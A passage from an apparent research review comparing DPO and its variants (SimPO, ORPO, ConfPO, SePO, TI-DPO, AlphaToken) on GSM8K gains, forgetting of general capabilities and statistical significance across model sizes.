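Li tested whether variants of DPO differ from the original when they share the same code, data and optimiser. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each of 20 losses, including DPO's, on preference pairs made from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems. The losses included SimPO, ORPO, IPO, CPO and DPOP, but not SePO, ConfPO or TI-DPO. Nineteen comparisons with DPO at the usual 5% significance level would produce about one false positive by chance, so Li divided the threshold by 19. No variant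 scored significantly higher than DPO's 49.8% on GSM8K at this stricter threshold.

The lack of a significant difference does not show that the variants are equally good. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO and DPOP 3.9, and both leads would have passed an uncorrected test. Li estimates that five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which is far too optimistic given that ORPO's four-point lead did not reach the threshold. A bug also kept many of the repeated runs from using different random seeds. Twelve of the 20 variants ended every run with an identical training loss, although the table lists varying accuracies for all of them. Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods at this size, and their ranking did not change.

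Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. But Li ran it with a $\beta$ of 0.1, far below the range that Meng and colleagues recommend. At 0.1, the chosen answer's average log-probability has to exceed the rejected one's by 5 nats per token to reach the target margin of 0.5. The result is weak evidence about SimPO at its intended settings, or about SePO and ConfPO. With the same $\beta$ on a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first among the offline methods, at 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%, so rankings from small models evidently don't carry over to larger ones.

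Li's training targeted GSM8K, so these scores measure learning rather than retention. To measure retention, he tested six of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, a larger version of the Winograd test. The average score was 59.3% before training and between 59.0% and 59.5% afterwards, while GSM8K scores rose by 8 to 27 points. The results at 7 billion parameters were similar. But all three tests compare the probabilities of fixed options, so they could not have revealed the kind of failure Yuan found when the model had to write a label itself.

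Li's results and those of Meng and colleagues are strong evidence that DPO's effect on GSM8K accuracy depends on the preference data. Accuracy rose when the preference pairs were arithmetic problems but fell when they were general instructions. The subject of the data predicts broader forgetting less reliably. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal mixture with general instruction and preference data, some capabilities suffered less and others more.

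Model size showed no consistent effect on forgetting either, although the scores of small and medium models fell more on some tests. The strength of training had a clearer effect, at least for instruction fine-tuning. Blending the trained weights with the original ones and training fewer parameters with LoRA both reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the improvement on legal tasks.

### A direct test of SePO, ConfPO and TI-DPO

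In *AlphaToken*, Liu, Wu and Du (2026) report capability and preference scores for all three token-level methods. They fine-tuned three models on UltraChat conversations, tested them, trained them on UltraFeedback pairs and tested them again. Every method had the same data, optimiser and training budget, and each result is an average over three runs. Each cell below gives the average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU and GSM8K, then the average win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in percent.

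| | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.9 / 3.1 | 45.1 / 8.6 | 62.5 / 14.1 |
| DPO | 40.2 / 11.1 | 43.6 / 20.9 | 60.8 / 32.1 |
| ConfPO | 40.5 / 15.1 | 44.3 / 26.7 | 61.5 / 33.8 |
| SePO | 38.6 / 15.9 | 42.7 / 26.6 | 60.2 / 34.0 |
| TI-DPO | 40.9 / 13.9 | 44.3 / 25.0 | 61.6 / 32.3 |
| AlphaToken | 41.4 / 17.6 | 44.4 / 29.6 | 62.3 / 36.7 |

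All four established methods incurred an alignment tax, with lower scores on every benchmark for every model, 48 comparisons in all. The average loss was about 1.7 points for DPO, 1.1 for ConfPO, 0.9 for TI-DPO and 2.7 for SePO. Among these four, SePO had the highest win rate on two models and was within 0.1 points of the highest on the third, but it had the lowest accuracy on all three.

The differences between methods are small compared with the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The gap between two methods therefore has a standard error of roughly 0.4. ConfPO's 0.3-point advantage over DPO on the Llama model could easily be due to chance. Its advantages on the other two models and TI-DPO's on all three are about twice the standard error and consistently in the same direction. SePO's extra loss is clearest on the Llama model, where it scored 1.6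 points below DPO and lost 4 points on ARC-Challenge alone.

DPO lowered each model's GSM8K score by about 2.6 points, while TI-DPO lowered it by 1.2 to 1.5 points and ConfPO by 1.0 to 2.0. On HellaSwag, however, ConfPO lowered the Llama model's score by 2.7 points, compared with 1.6 for DPO.

Liu and colleagues did not include SimPO, the most useful comparison. Without it, nobody can tell whether the masks in ConfPO and SePO reduced or increased the damage from their SimPO-type loss. They were also testing rivals to their own method, and shared training settings may suit some methods better than others.

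The measured loss again depends heavily on the baseline. Before fine-tuning on UltraChat, the three models averaged 45.7%, 51.2% and 68.2% on the same four benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered these averages by 4 to 6 points, two to four times as much as DPO did afterwards. Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 37.0% to 25.4% in this step. This agrees with *CapTrack*'s finding that fine-tuning on examples does more harm than preference training. Even a DPO variant that caused no loss would therefore have prevented only a minority of the total.

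AlphaToken, the new method in the study, is also a token mask, but its rule takes retention into account. It gives each token the value

$$\Phi(y_t) = \big\langle \nabla\ell_t,\, \nabla J_{\mathrm{target}}\big\rangle + \lambda\,\big\langle \nabla\ell_t,\, F(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big\rangle$$

and keeps the half of the tokens with the highest values. Here $\nabla\ell_t$ is the gradient from training on the token, and $J_{\mathrm{target}}$ is the loss on 32 held-out examples of the new task. The first term is large if training on the token helps with that task. In the second, $\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is how far the weights have moved, and $F$ measures how sensitive the starting model's predictions are to each weight. This term is positive when training on the token would pull sensitive weights back towards their starting values. The full method also counts a token's influence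 on later tokens. It lost only 0.2 to 0.7 points in the comparison.

An experiment on Gemma with ordinary fine-tuning on code suggests that the rule used to build the mask matters more than masking itself. The model averaged 51.2% on the general benchmarks before training and 45.2% after training on every token. It averaged only 46.6% with a mask based on the first term alone, but 52.2% with one based on the second term alone. The model trained with the second mask also did as well on HumanEval as the one trained on every token.

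Other fine-tuning evidence is more favourable to masking in general. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge lowered accuracy on four other tests by an average of 6.6 points. Token masking reduced this loss to 1.5 points and still produced a higher score on ARC-Challenge (76.4% against 72.8%), so the smaller loss was not simply the result of learning less. Both of these experiments trained only on correct answers, whereas preference training also pushes down the probability of rejected answers.
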